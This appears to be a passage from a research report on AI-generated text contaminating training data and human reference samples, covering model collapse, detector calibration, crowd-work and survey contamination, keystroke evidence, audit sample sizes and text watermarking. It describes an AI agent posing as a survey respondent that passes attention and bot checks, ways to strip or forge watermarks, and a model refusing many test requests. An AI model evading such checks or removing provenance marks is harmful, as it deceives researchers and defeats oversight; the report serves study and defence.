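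Theoretical results are more encouraging for training on mixed data. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, Wang, Niu and Li (2026) prove that training still converges if every round includes some real data. They drop the assumption that the data follow a normal or other simple distribution, and instead assume a model flexible enough to approximate almost any distribution. The rate of convergence is the lower of two limits, one set by how fast the model would learn from clean data and the other by the share of real data. A small share can therefore slow progress without reversing it. This result requires a continuing supply of real data, whereas the accumulation results require only the original set.

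### Models trained on the present web

All of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers chose each generation's training data and usually trained each model on the output of a single predecessor. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, point out that AI text on the real web comes from many models, some of which retrieve one another's output. People also choose what to publish and often edit it first. Different models might cancel out some of one another's errors, or they might share gaps.

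None of these studies compared a deployed model with an otherwise identical one trained on web data without AI text. That would require training a large model twice and finding a way to remove the AI text from one copy of the data. Commercial models have kept improving while AI text has spread, which counts against a rapid, general collapse. But developers also select their data, add human feedback and change their training methods, which could hide some damage. Average test scores might not reflect the loss of a rare dialect or an unusual way of arguing.

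Uniform output isn't good evidence of collapse on its own. Zeng and colleagues found that AI texts were more similar to one another than human texts were, but a model first trained only on human writing could produce the same result if later training gave it a uniform style. To show collapse, researchers would need to find that variety falls from one generation of models to the next and that AI text in the training data causes the fall.

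For the first step, Gu and colleagues convert a model's outputs into lists of numbers and measure how many different directions those lists cover. A collapsing model's outputs cover fewer directions. The method needs only the outputs, so an outsider could apply it to a commercial model, but the researchers validated it on a simulated training loop. A decline over several product versions could also come from a deliberate change in style.

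### Similar loops in detectors

A detector can enter a loop of its own if the operator refills its reference data with texts that have passed it. Suppose that every month the operator collects a large batch of new texts, keeps those that pass, discards the previous reference, and sets the threshold to flag 1% of the new one. Suppose also that people wrote all of these texts. The first threshold flags 1% of human writing. The next reference lacks that 1%, so the next threshold cuts off another 1% of what remains. After t thresholds,

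share of human writing that passes = 0.99ᵗ.

The detector wrongly flags 9.6% of human texts at the tenth threshold and 63% at the hundredth. The 37% it still accepts matches the variance left in the earlier example because both shrink by 1% per round, though for different reasons. Larger samples would slow the collapse of the fitted distribution, but they wouldn't help here, because the detector removes the same kind of writing every time.

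Keeping old data helps in this loop too. If the operator adds each filtered batch to all the earlier ones, including the first unfiltered batch, the hundredth threshold wrongly flags only about 5% of human texts. In practice, some AI texts would pass the filter and push the threshold the other way, so the result could be too many flags or too few.

None of the collapse experiments described here included a detector retrained on its own classifications. The closest is Zhang and Chen's study of a program that chooses which measurements a model may use. They used a dataset of 71 samples with 4,088 gene measurements each, and each generation's model supplied the labels for the next. The program then selected the genes that seemed most relevant to those labels. Over 100 random splits of the data, its selections drifted away from those it would have made with the real labels.

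The harm lasted even when the researchers trained the final model on real labels, because the program had already discarded some useful genes. A detector that had stopped using an informative feature of writing might have the same problem, although the model in this study predicted a quantity and did not sort texts into human and AI. Zhang and Chen found that keeping real labels for a fixed share of the samples reduced the damage. Accumulating data could prevent the damage, but only if the useful measurements still ranked above the others in the combined data.

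A detector might also be affected by collapse in the language model it uses for scoring. An anomaly detector that treats improbable text as suspicious would flag unusual human writers more often. If its model had kept 37% of the original variance, and the operator set the threshold to flag 1% of the model's own output, the detector would flag 12% of the original human distribution. Detectors based on predictability treat probable text as a sign of AI, so a model that had lost rare styles would make unusual writers look more human, while people who wrote in the most common styles could look more like AI. The collapse studies did not test either effect.

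Research on collapse also doesn't establish that a dataset is fit to be a detector's reference. If each round of accumulation adds a synthetic batch as large as the original human one, 90% of the dataset is synthetic after nine rounds. A model trained on it may still work well, but the dataset would be a very poor sample of human writing. Under the earlier bound on contaminated reference data, a detector set to flag 1% of this dataset could catch at most 1.1% of similar AI text.

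### Filtering training data with detectors

Developers can also use a detector to keep AI text out of training data. Drayson and colleagues trained one on MAGE, a labelled collection of human text from ten subject areas and output from 27 language models. The detector's AUROC was 0.986 on similar texts and 0.943 on a harder set with four new subject areas and text from GPT-4, which was not among the 27 models.

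Instead of deleting suspicious texts, they made them less likely to enter the training set. If the detector gives a text a probability q of being AI-written, its chance of selection is proportional to

(1 − q)ᵇ

where b is at least 1, and a higher b penalises AI-like text more strongly. They drew one and a half times as many texts as the pool contained, allowing repeats but using no text more than ten times.

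When the pool held equal amounts of human and synthetic text, the filter prevented the decline seen in models trained on the whole pool. After nine generations, perplexity was between 1.5% and 26% lower than without the filter, depending on the model and how it chose tokens. The models also did better than those trained on the human texts alone, so some of the synthetic text was useful. Part of that advantage may come from having more training examples, since the human texts made up only half of the pool.

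The experiment favoured filtering because, without the filter, the synthetic text became easier to detect as the models got worse. Current commercial models have not declined in this way, so their output may be harder to detect. A filter's mistakes could also cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent. For example, a filter that shared early detectors' tendency to flag non-native English speakers would remove much of that group's writing.

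*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) evaluates whole collections of text instead of single texts. Its program measures the variety of vocabulary, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It then calculates how far these measurements are from those for human text written before generative AI became common, using the same kind of adjusted distance that some detectors apply to a model's activations.

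The tests were very small. On 36 artificial collections, the combined score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true share of contamination, slightly below the 0.97 for vocabulary alone. Most of that contamination was repetitive text that the researchers wrote themselves, which makes vocabulary unusually informative. In a separate test with text from small language models, the AUROC for single documents ranged from 0.82 to 0.96 when none of the scoring models was related to the generator. The researchers did not test text from repeated generations of training, so the results concern synthetic text in general rather than collapse.

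The study's most useful finding may be how much the false alarm rate depends on the documents used to set the threshold. With a 5% threshold set from the same 15 documents that defined normal text, the program wrongly flagged 21% of clean encyclopaedic, legal and clinical samples. Setting the threshold from a separate set of 100 clean documents brought the false alarm rate to between 4% and 7% in all six subject areas. Most of these samples came from templates, so real documents might vary more.

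They also tested whether removing suspicious text improved a model. They hid eight invented facts in a collection that was 70% synthetic and trained a small model on it. The model learned nearly all the facts without any filtering, so there was no damage to repair. Removing the most suspicious 75% of the collection deleted some of the documents containing the facts, and the model's recall fell from 100% to 75% in one version and from 88% to 63% in the other.

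Both filters depend on text of known origin. Drayson and colleagues' detector needs labelled human and AI examples, and SynthSentry needs a sample from before generative AI. Neither team measured how often its filter would reject current human writing. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers preserve access to the original human data and keep collecting new data that language models did not generate.

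## Obtaining samples known to be human

An engineer who wants human reference data can preserve old text or collect new text. Old text contains almost no chatbot output, but it represents today's writers less well every year. New text is current, but the engineer has to find out whether a person really composed it. The main methods differ in what they establish and in how they distort the sample:

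| Method | What it can establish | What it distorts or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Archive from before ChatGPT | No current chatbot wrote the text | Style and subjects go out of date |
| Dated hash of a file | The file existed by that date | Says nothing about who wrote it |
| Paid writing online | Someone's account submitted the text | An unknown share is AI text, and regular paid participants are over-represented |
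| Keystroke record | Someone or something entered the text key by key | The words may come from elsewhere |
| Supervised session | A person composed the text without AI | Texts are short, set to order and limited to people willing to take part |

### Archives from before ChatGPT

Wordfreq was an open-source program that tracked how often people used words in more than 40 languages. Its sources included Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, Twitter and Reddit (Slashdot, *Project Analyzing Human Language Usage Shuts Down*, 2024). In September 2024 its creator, Robyn Speer, announced that the data would remain a snapshot of language up to 2021. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer doubted that anyone had reliable data on how people have used language since then.

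Speer's main reason was that AI text had filled the web and skewed the counts. ChatGPT used "delve" so often, for example, that the word's overall frequency rose about tenfold. X, formerly Twitter, had also stopped offering its raw data, and Reddit had begun to charge for its archives, so recent text was harder to get, whether people or AI had written it. Speer also no longer wanted to do work that might benefit generative AI.

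The claim that nobody has reliable information now looks slightly too strong, because researchers have since measured changes in spontaneous podcast speech. But those recordings can't replace written text as a reference for an AI-text detector.

Other collections from before ChatGPT remain useful, and a catalogue can help researchers find them. It should record when someone saved a permanent copy of the files, as well as the date printed on each text, because a website's owner can rewrite a page with AI in 2026 and leave "2019" at the top.

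A published cryptographic hash can show that a file existed by a certain date. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma gives a different string, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly make a second file that matches. If an archivist published a file's hash in a newspaper in 2021, anyone with the file can recompute the hash today and confirm that the file hasn't changed. But a hash published in 2026 can't show that a file dates from 2019, so this works only for archives that someone hashed in time.

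An early date doesn't prove human authorship either, since spam programs and weaker language models were already producing text. Speer considered the older spam manageable because it was often easy to identify.

Because nothing new is added to an archive of human text, it stays free of AI text but becomes outdated. When Ren and colleagues calibrated a method on abstracts from 2010, it estimated that 15.1% of sentences in abstracts from 2020 were AI text, although the true share was close to zero. An archive from 2021 also contains little human writing on subjects that have become common since.

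### Paying people to write

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, showed early on that buying new text from people online might not yield human writing. They repeated a 2019 study in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, summarised medical abstracts. They judged the 46 new summaries with a classifier trained on the 2019 summaries and ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. It labelled 21 as AI-written at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 at 98%. The researchers therefore estimated that workers had used AI for 33% to 46% of the summaries.

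The classifier was checked against a record of each worker's typing and pasting. Workers had typed only five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five human. This is weak support, because five texts without a false alarm are compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 45%. The check also assumes that workers composed whatever they typed.

The same team and others then estimated that about a third of 168 workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, used AI for the task (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). They also assigned 720 workers at random to nine versions of the task, which combined requests not to use AI with obstacles to copying the abstract. Estimated AI use was 27.6% with no restrictions and about 16% when the researchers directly asked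 workers not to use AI and either blocked copying and pasting or showed the abstract as an image. Of 31 workers whose behaviour or text gave clear signs of AI use, only 11 admitted it.

These measures have drawbacks. Blocking pasting removes a useful clue to AI use. Among summaries the classifier labelled human, those by workers who had received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. The request may have changed how people wrote, or it may have reduced the number of AI-assisted summaries that the classifier mislabelled as human.

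*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), a much larger study, gives a lower figure for research tasks in general. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues asked people who used ChatGPT at least weekly to donate their chat histories, and matched these with records of the same people's work on Prolific, rather than using a detector of AI text. The 408 participants had made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. An AI model read any chats that took place during a task and judged whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer.

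Workers had used ChatGPT in 1.00% of submissions (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%), with no detectable rise over the period. Although 68% of the workers had used it for a submission at least once, 21 of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without those 21, the rate would have been 0.40%.

The true rate may be higher, because 76.5% of the workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not collect. But Prolific also has workers who rarely use ChatGPT, which would lower the rate for the platform as a whole.

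The 1% is also an average over many kinds of study, including ones that asked only for ratings or choices. An engineer collecting essays needs the rate for writing tasks, which could be closer to the 30% found for summaries. In the earlier example, 1% contamination lowered the detection rate only from 75% to 63%. With 30% contamination, no detector set to flag 1% of its reference data could catch more than 3.3% of similar AI text.

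People collecting human samples can't rely on payment rules to deter AI use, at least as researchers now apply them. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, about the same rate as for unassisted ones. Of the submissions that broke an explicit ban on AI, researchers approved all 60 that had reached a payment decision.

### AI agents in online surveys

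*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* points out that researchers have treated careful, coherent answers as a sign of good data for two decades. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether an AI agent could produce such answers with no person involved. Westwood's agent used OpenAI's o4-mini model to answer as an invented person with a fixed age, income and education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17. However, it named 74.8% of US state capitals, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

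The experiment shows that an agent can pass these checks, but not how many agents are taking surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that finishing one survey from a link is much easier than maintaining an account on a platform that checks identities, devices and behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

A study funded by Prolific supports their view. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey providers as probably not human, but about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The flagged responses were poor, which suggests older scripted bots more than modern AI agents. Prolific's detection tool made no mistakes on 125 AI and 124 human responses. Westwood replies that nobody outside Prolific can verify the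 results, because it hasn't given external researchers access to the tool.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests for AI agents on 211 people whom research assistants surveyed in person. The tests included typing speed, instructions visible only to software, and questions that an AI can answer but few people can. More than 16% of the in-person participants failed some of the tests. Without this group, the researchers might have taken such failures as signs of AI agents.

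The final screen used the five tests that worked best and flagged anyone who failed at least one. It flagged 2.4% of the in-person participants and every commercial AI agent given simple instructions. Online, it flagged 6.0% of participants on Prolific, 19.6% on Qualtrics and 41.0% on MTurk. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag the same 2.4% of humans online as in person, the correction formula for web surveys gives an agent share of 3.7% on Prolific and 39.5% on MTurk. The difference in flag rates between Prolific and the in-person group was small enough to be chance.

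The true shares could be lower, because people at home can look up answers and paste text, which the assistants' presence would have discouraged. The researchers also chose the five tests partly for their low failure rates among the same 211 people, so 2.4% may be slightly too low. Some agents could also have escaped detection. An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that passed every test it attempted, but running it cost $6.23 per survey, and the survey paid $1.

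Even a sample without AI agents may not contain the intended people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found that apparent survey bots were often people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the payment. Their writing would be a poor reference for the population they claimed to belong to. A credential proving that an account belongs to a person would not exclude them, or stop the account holder from pasting in AI text.

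### Keystroke records and supervised writing

A recording of the writing process gives the collector more evidence than the finished text does. People who compose as they type tend to pause before words and sentences and go back to revise, while people who copy a text type more steadily.

In *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024) used these differences to identify copied essays. Before ChatGPT's release, they had collected 4,992 essays from MTurk workers, along with a record of every key press. They later paid other workers to retype 500 of the best. A classifier distinguished composed essays from retyped ones with 99% accuracy. Unlike cheats, though, the workers who retyped essays had no reason to hide it.

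Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, made the task more realistic by asking students to write unaided in one session and to retype or paraphrase ChatGPT's answers in another. F1 ranged from 64% to 96% across tests on writers and texts that were not in the training data. The detector performed worse when the researchers simulated attempts to deceive it. The unaided session always came first, so greater familiarity with the task may explain part of the difference between the sessions.

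A keystroke record can show that someone typed the words but not where they came from. A student can read a chatbot's essay on a phone and type it out. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) reports that, for detectors using only the timing of key presses, the average gap between composing and copying is about 1.28 standard deviations. If both groups' scores followed normal distributions of equal width, a detector that wrongly rejected 1% of genuine writers would catch only 15% of copyists. Crossley and colleagues also used revisions, which probably helps explain their better result, but a copyist can make false starts and corrections on purpose.

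Keystroke records are more useful for detecting software. In Zhang and colleagues' study, typing patterns alone flagged every commercial agent that worked without human help and none of the in-person participants. But Westwood's agent typed one key at a time with plausible errors, so this advantage may not last.

To rule out copying, someone has to watch the writer and control what else is in the room. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, say that live sessions in which participants answer a researcher aloud give the strongest verification. These sessions take far more staff time, and recording them raises privacy concerns. Spoken answers also aren't samples of written prose. An engineer could have people write under supervision instead, but an essay written in half an hour on a set question differs from one that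 a student revises at home for a week.

Rilla and colleagues also describe "spillover", in which AI changes how people behave even when they aren't using it. A reference sample should include some of this behaviour, such as chatbot phrases that people now use themselves. But participants who know that the researcher is looking for AI text may avoid those phrases during the session. The sample would then be entirely human but still make the detector's false alarm rate look too low.

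### METR's disappearing control group

People may also refuse to work without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this when trying to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. In its first experiment, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones.

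The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers recorded how long each task took. Over 800 tasks, the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR concluded that these figures did not reliably measure AI's effect. More developers than before were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI.

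Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to 70 of them and cuts the other 30 to two hours each, so it saves 24% of the total time. If the developer withholds half of those 30 tasks, the experiment will measure a saving of 14%. If the developer withholds all of them, it will measure no saving. Random assignment doesn't correct this bias, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

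METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, though it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speed-up. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away, but it thinks they stayed away mainly because they expected more of AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

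METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks, and observation of developers' normal work. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop them from choosing tasks to suit the experiment, but even fewer developers might agree to take part.

The same thing could happen to a reference sample of human writing, even if every label is correct. In the earlier example of drift, a quarter of writers had moved towards AI style, and the detector wrongly flagged 3.1% of people overall. If that quarter refused to write without AI, a supervised sample would include only the other writers, and the measured rate would be 1%. Anyone collecting such a sample should at least record how many people decline and why. Some may no longer write anything without AI, and the operator then has to decide whether their AI-assisted text counts as normal.

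### How many verified texts an audit needs

Checking an existing detector takes far fewer texts than training a new one. Suppose an operator collects n current texts under supervision, runs the detector at its usual threshold, and gets no flags. If the true false alarm rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

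With 300 texts, the bound is about 1%. A detector with a higher false alarm rate than that would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300. The bound rises if the detector flags any of the texts:

| Verified human texts | Upper bound, no flags | Upper bound, one flag | Upper bound, three flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
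| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.26% |

Even a detector with an actual false alarm rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of raising no flags on 300 human texts. An operator who needs to show that the rate is below 1% should therefore plan for a larger sample.

The calculation treats the texts as independent, so it is best to collect one from each person. If 60 people write five texts each, and the detector's errors on one person's texts have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 texts provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. If the detector flags none of them, the upper bound on its false positive rate is then about 3%.

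AI text hidden in the sample makes the audit too pessimistic, whereas it has the opposite effect when an operator uses the sample to set a threshold. If three of the 300 texts are AI output and the detector flags only those three, the bound rises to 2.6% even though the detector flagged no human text. Such mistakes might lead an operator to distrust a good detector, but they wouldn't hide a bad one. Missing the people who refuse to take part is more dangerous, because it can make a bad detector look good.

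Three hundred texts are less adequate for setting a new threshold. A threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts would usually have an actual false alarm rate between 0.2% and 2.4%, and the operator would need other texts to check it. An audit seems affordable, though. Crossley and colleagues paid $12 for a session that included one essay, so 300 essays would cost $3,600 at that price, plus supervision. The operator would have to repeat the audit as people's writing changes and whenever the maker updates the detector.

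The upper bound is much higher for small groups within the sample. If 30 of the 300 writers are non-native English speakers and the detector flags none of them, the upper bound for that group is 9.5%. To bring it down to 1%, the operator would need texts from 300 non-native speakers.

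## Watermarks and signed records of origin

AI companies can mark what their own models produce instead of collecting verified human writing. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, and anyone who holds the secret key can test for it. Because the key is random, the operator can calculate the test's false alarm rate without human reference data, and the rate doesn't rise when people start to write like chatbots. Files such as photographs can carry signed records of where they came from and who vouches for that. Either kind of mark can be good evidence that AI was involved, but a missing mark is very weak evidence that a person did the work.

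### Testing for a secret key

The best-known scheme is the one that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) sets out how it works:

1. Before the model picks each token, a program feeds the secret key and the preceding tokens into a random number generator.
2. The generator's output marks a share γ of the vocabulary as favoured.
3. The program adds a fixed amount δ to the model's score for every favoured token, which makes each one e^δ times as likely relative to the rest.
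4. The model picks a token at random using the adjusted probabilities.

With δ = 2, favoured tokens become 7.4 times as likely relative to the others. If two words are equally suitable and the key favours only one, the model picks that one 88% of the time instead of 50%.

A detector with the same key rebuilds the lists and counts the favoured tokens. If the writer didn't know the key, each token has a chance γ of being favoured. The count in a text of T tokens then averages γT, with a variance of Tγ(1 − γ), so the test computes

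z = (favoured count − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

If γ is 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens has an expected count of 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. A text with 130 favoured tokens therefore has z = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. About one in 75,000 unmarked texts would reach 130 by chance. An operator who accepts a 1% false alarm rate can flag any text of this length with at least 117 favoured tokens.

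This calculation doesn't depend on how people write. *BiMark* (2025) explains that unmarked text has a favoured share close to γ because the lists are random. This is equally true of an essay from 2015, an essay by someone who has picked up a chatbot's vocabulary, and the output of a model without the watermark. The contamination and drift that damage other detectors therefore don't change this threshold. The test could still work even if nobody without the key could tell AI prose from human prose.

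The calculation assumes that the tokens behave like independent coin tosses, but repetition can break this assumption. Suppose a text of 200 tokens repeats one 20-token phrase ten times. Each copy gets almost the same result, so 13 favoured tokens in the phrase become 130 in the text. The chance of that is 13%, but the calculation would give one in 75,000. A detector can avoid this error by counting each repeated sequence only once.

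People also quote chatbots. If a student quotes the 200-token passage from the earlier example in a 1,000-token essay, and half of the other 800 tokens are favoured, z for the whole essay is 1.9, below the 1% threshold of 2.33. A detector that checked each passage separately would still find the quotation, and a teacher could wrongly conclude from this correct detection that the student had passed off AI text as their own.

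The false alarm rate is also an average over possible keys. If a company uses one key for millions of texts, some common legal phrase might happen to contain many favoured tokens and trigger false alarms. The company can look for such cases in any large collection of unmarked text, including AI output.

### SynthID-Text

Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme changes the model's probabilities, but SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, can mark text without changing them on average. *MirrorMark* (2026) describes SynthID-Text's method as a tournament. For a tournament of three rounds, the program draws eight candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, so the same token may appear several times. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate a value for every round. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes a version in which each value is 0 or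 1. In each round, the program pairs the candidates and keeps the one with the higher value from each pair, choosing at random if they tie. The last remaining candidate becomes the next token.

The detector recalculates these values for the finished text and averages them. The average is about 0.5 without a watermark and higher with one. For a tournament with a single round, the expected average is

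0.5 + 0.25 × chance that the two candidates differ.

If the model chooses between two equally likely words, the candidates differ half the time and the average is 0.625. If one word has a 99% probability, the candidates almost always match and the average is 0.505, which is very hard to tell from unmarked text.

The text keeps its quality because, over all possible keys, each candidate is equally likely to win. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) notes that this guarantee covers one response at a time. With a fixed key, repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike. SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting that alters the probabilities to make detection easier.

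Google put the watermark into its Gemini chatbots in 2024 and compared user ratings of about 20 million marked and unmarked responses, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). Google found no difference in quality. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google ran the comparison itself, published only totals, and used the setting that preserves quality by design.

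They ran their own test of the public software on two open models, with 500 general questions and 364 programming problems. They set each threshold to flag 1% of the same models' unmarked output, so they needed no human text:

| Result | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked prose caught at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose caught at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| AUROC for prose, full length | 0.78 | 0.82 |
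| AUROC for code, full length | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Programs that worked, with watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Programs that worked, without watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% |

The watermark changed the prose no more than a different random seed did. It may have reduced the share of correct programs by about three percentage points for Llama and not at all for Gemma.

These detection rates are lower than those of the best style-based detectors. Pangram missed none of the AI passages in Epoch AI's test, although those passages were longer and came from different models. So on fresh, unedited AI prose, a watermark may well catch less than these detectors do, and its main advantage is a false alarm rate that holds for current human writing.

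A better detector might narrow the gap. Nemecek and colleagues used a plain average of the values, whereas Google's software also includes a trained detector. But a trained detector again depends on examples. *TextSeal* (2026) computes a z-score instead of using SynthID's Bayesian detector, because a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation.

Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text for Claude models launched from August 2026 (*How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026). It has since extended the mark to older models, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 of them. For six of the older ones, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the model's token-sampling settings.

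### Short, predictable and rewritten text

The evidence for a watermark grows with the square root of a text's length. In the Kirchenbauer scheme with γ = 0.5, if the model picks favoured tokens 65% of the time, the expected z is 0.3 × √T. If someone then replaces half of the marked text with unmarked text, the favoured share falls to 57.5% and the expected z halves:

| Tokens | Expected z, fully marked | Expected z, half replaced |
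|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 800 | 8.5 | 4.2 |

An edited text therefore has to be four times as long to give the same evidence. Scattered edits do more damage because the lists depend on the preceding tokens, so changing one word also disturbs the result for the next. Nemecek and colleagues mention a variant that uses one fixed list for all tokens, which withstands editing better but is easier to reverse-engineer.

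The key has little influence on word choice when text is predictable. Anthropic's example is a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, *Principia*, where the only right next word is "Mathematica". *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) notes that a stricter watermark, which allows only favoured words, can damage text in such places. A milder one leaves the word unchanged, so that word provides no evidence of the watermark. In Nemecek and colleagues' experiment, between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

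A determined user can usually remove the mark. Nemecek and colleagues' review of earlier research finds that watermarks largely survive light edits, weaken substantially when a second model paraphrases the text, and do not survive translation. A general proof also shows that someone who can generate rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that preserves quality. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) likewise treats strong watermarking as impossible against a user who adapts to it. An advertised removal tool may still not work. One collected more than 10,000 stars on the software site GitHub within a week of Anthropic's announcement, without any published evidence that it was effective.

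Human writing can also acquire a watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own drafts could end up with marked documents. The risk is much greater for translation, because Claude chooses every word. When Claude only corrects grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words are still the writer's, and Anthropic says the changes may be too small to detect. The signal's strength therefore depends partly on how many words the AI chose, which is useful for assessing AI-polished text. But the company says the mark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

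### Checking the watermark from outside

A calculated false alarm rate is only as reliable as the company's implementation. Nemecek and colleagues found that no company had disclosed how it calibrates its deployed detector or how often that detector makes mistakes. Anthropic currently offers its detector in a private preview to some business customers and to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers.

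Desyatirikov tried to find Claude's watermark without the key. A watermark should make a model's choice of word depend on the tokens just before it in a way that ordinary preferences don't explain. Desyatirikov asked models to write a number and then pick one of four words, and checked whether the number affected the choice. Ten versions of this test found no sign of a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said was marked.

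Experiments on an open model suggested one possible reason. SynthID-Text doesn't mark a token if the same run of preceding tokens has already occurred. Published versions of the software check only the model's response for repeats, but a company could make its version check the prompt too. The number in the original test was in the prompt, so such a version would have left the model's choice unmarked.

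Desyatirikov then had the models assemble a 40-digit number themselves and varied only the last digit. On Fable, the average share of answers naming its most common fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on that digit. It varied by 7 points on Haiku 4.5 and 12 on Sonnet 5, neither of which was marked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than for others, which made the result inconclusive under the rules set in advance.

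After Anthropic listed the other two models as marked, Sonnet 5's variation rose to 47 points, in a pattern much like Fable's, while Haiku 4.5's hardly changed. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for Fable's behaviour. But an open model with no watermark varied by 59 points in the same test, so large variation is not enough to identify a watermark. Even a clear result would have shown only that a watermark existed, not how often Anthropic's detector wrongly reports one.

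### Forged and missing marks

*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) notes that attackers can reverse-engineer certain watermarking schemes and then remove the mark or add it to other text. Someone could discredit a genuine document by adding the mark to it. A forger may not need to break the scheme, since having Claude translate a person's article would produce a marked version.

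Missing watermarks are a more common problem. The software that runs a model adds the watermark as the model chooses tokens, so anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave that step out. Older AI text has no watermark, and detecting one in text from another company's model requires that company's key.

Running many detectors raises the risk of false alarms. If someone tests an unmarked text against 20 independent watermark keys, each with a 1% false alarm rate, there is an 18% chance that at least one test will flag it. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each test would need a rate of about 0.05%, and would then miss more marked text.

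Suppose that half of 1,000 texts are AI-written and half of those carry a watermark. A single test catches 39% of the watermarked texts, as in Nemecek and colleagues' experiment with 200 tokens, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 100 AI texts and 5 human ones, so a flagged text has a 95% chance of being AI-written. Of the 895 texts it doesn't flag, 495 are human, which raises the chance that an unflagged text is human from 50% before the test to 55%.

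Removing the flagged texts would lower the AI share of the reference data only from 50% to 45%. Losing five human texts would do little harm, because they would be a nearly random 1% and not the most AI-like ones. The flags also give a lower limit on the AI share, using the earlier formula with a false alarm rate that applies to current writing. Here the limit would be about 10%, far below the true 50%, because most of the AI texts are unmarked or escape detection.

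### Signed records under the C2PA standard

Files can carry a more definite record in the form of signed statements about their origin and history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an open standard for these statements. Camera makers and photo-editing software use it, according to Anthropic, and Claude attaches such records to the images it generates. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification calls each statement, such as which device took a picture or what someone edited, an "assertion".

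A camera that follows the standard would work roughly like this:

1. It takes a photograph and computes a cryptographic hash of the image.
2. It writes assertions that include this hash, details of the camera and a small preview of the picture.
3. It lists the assertions, each with its own hash, in a document called the claim.
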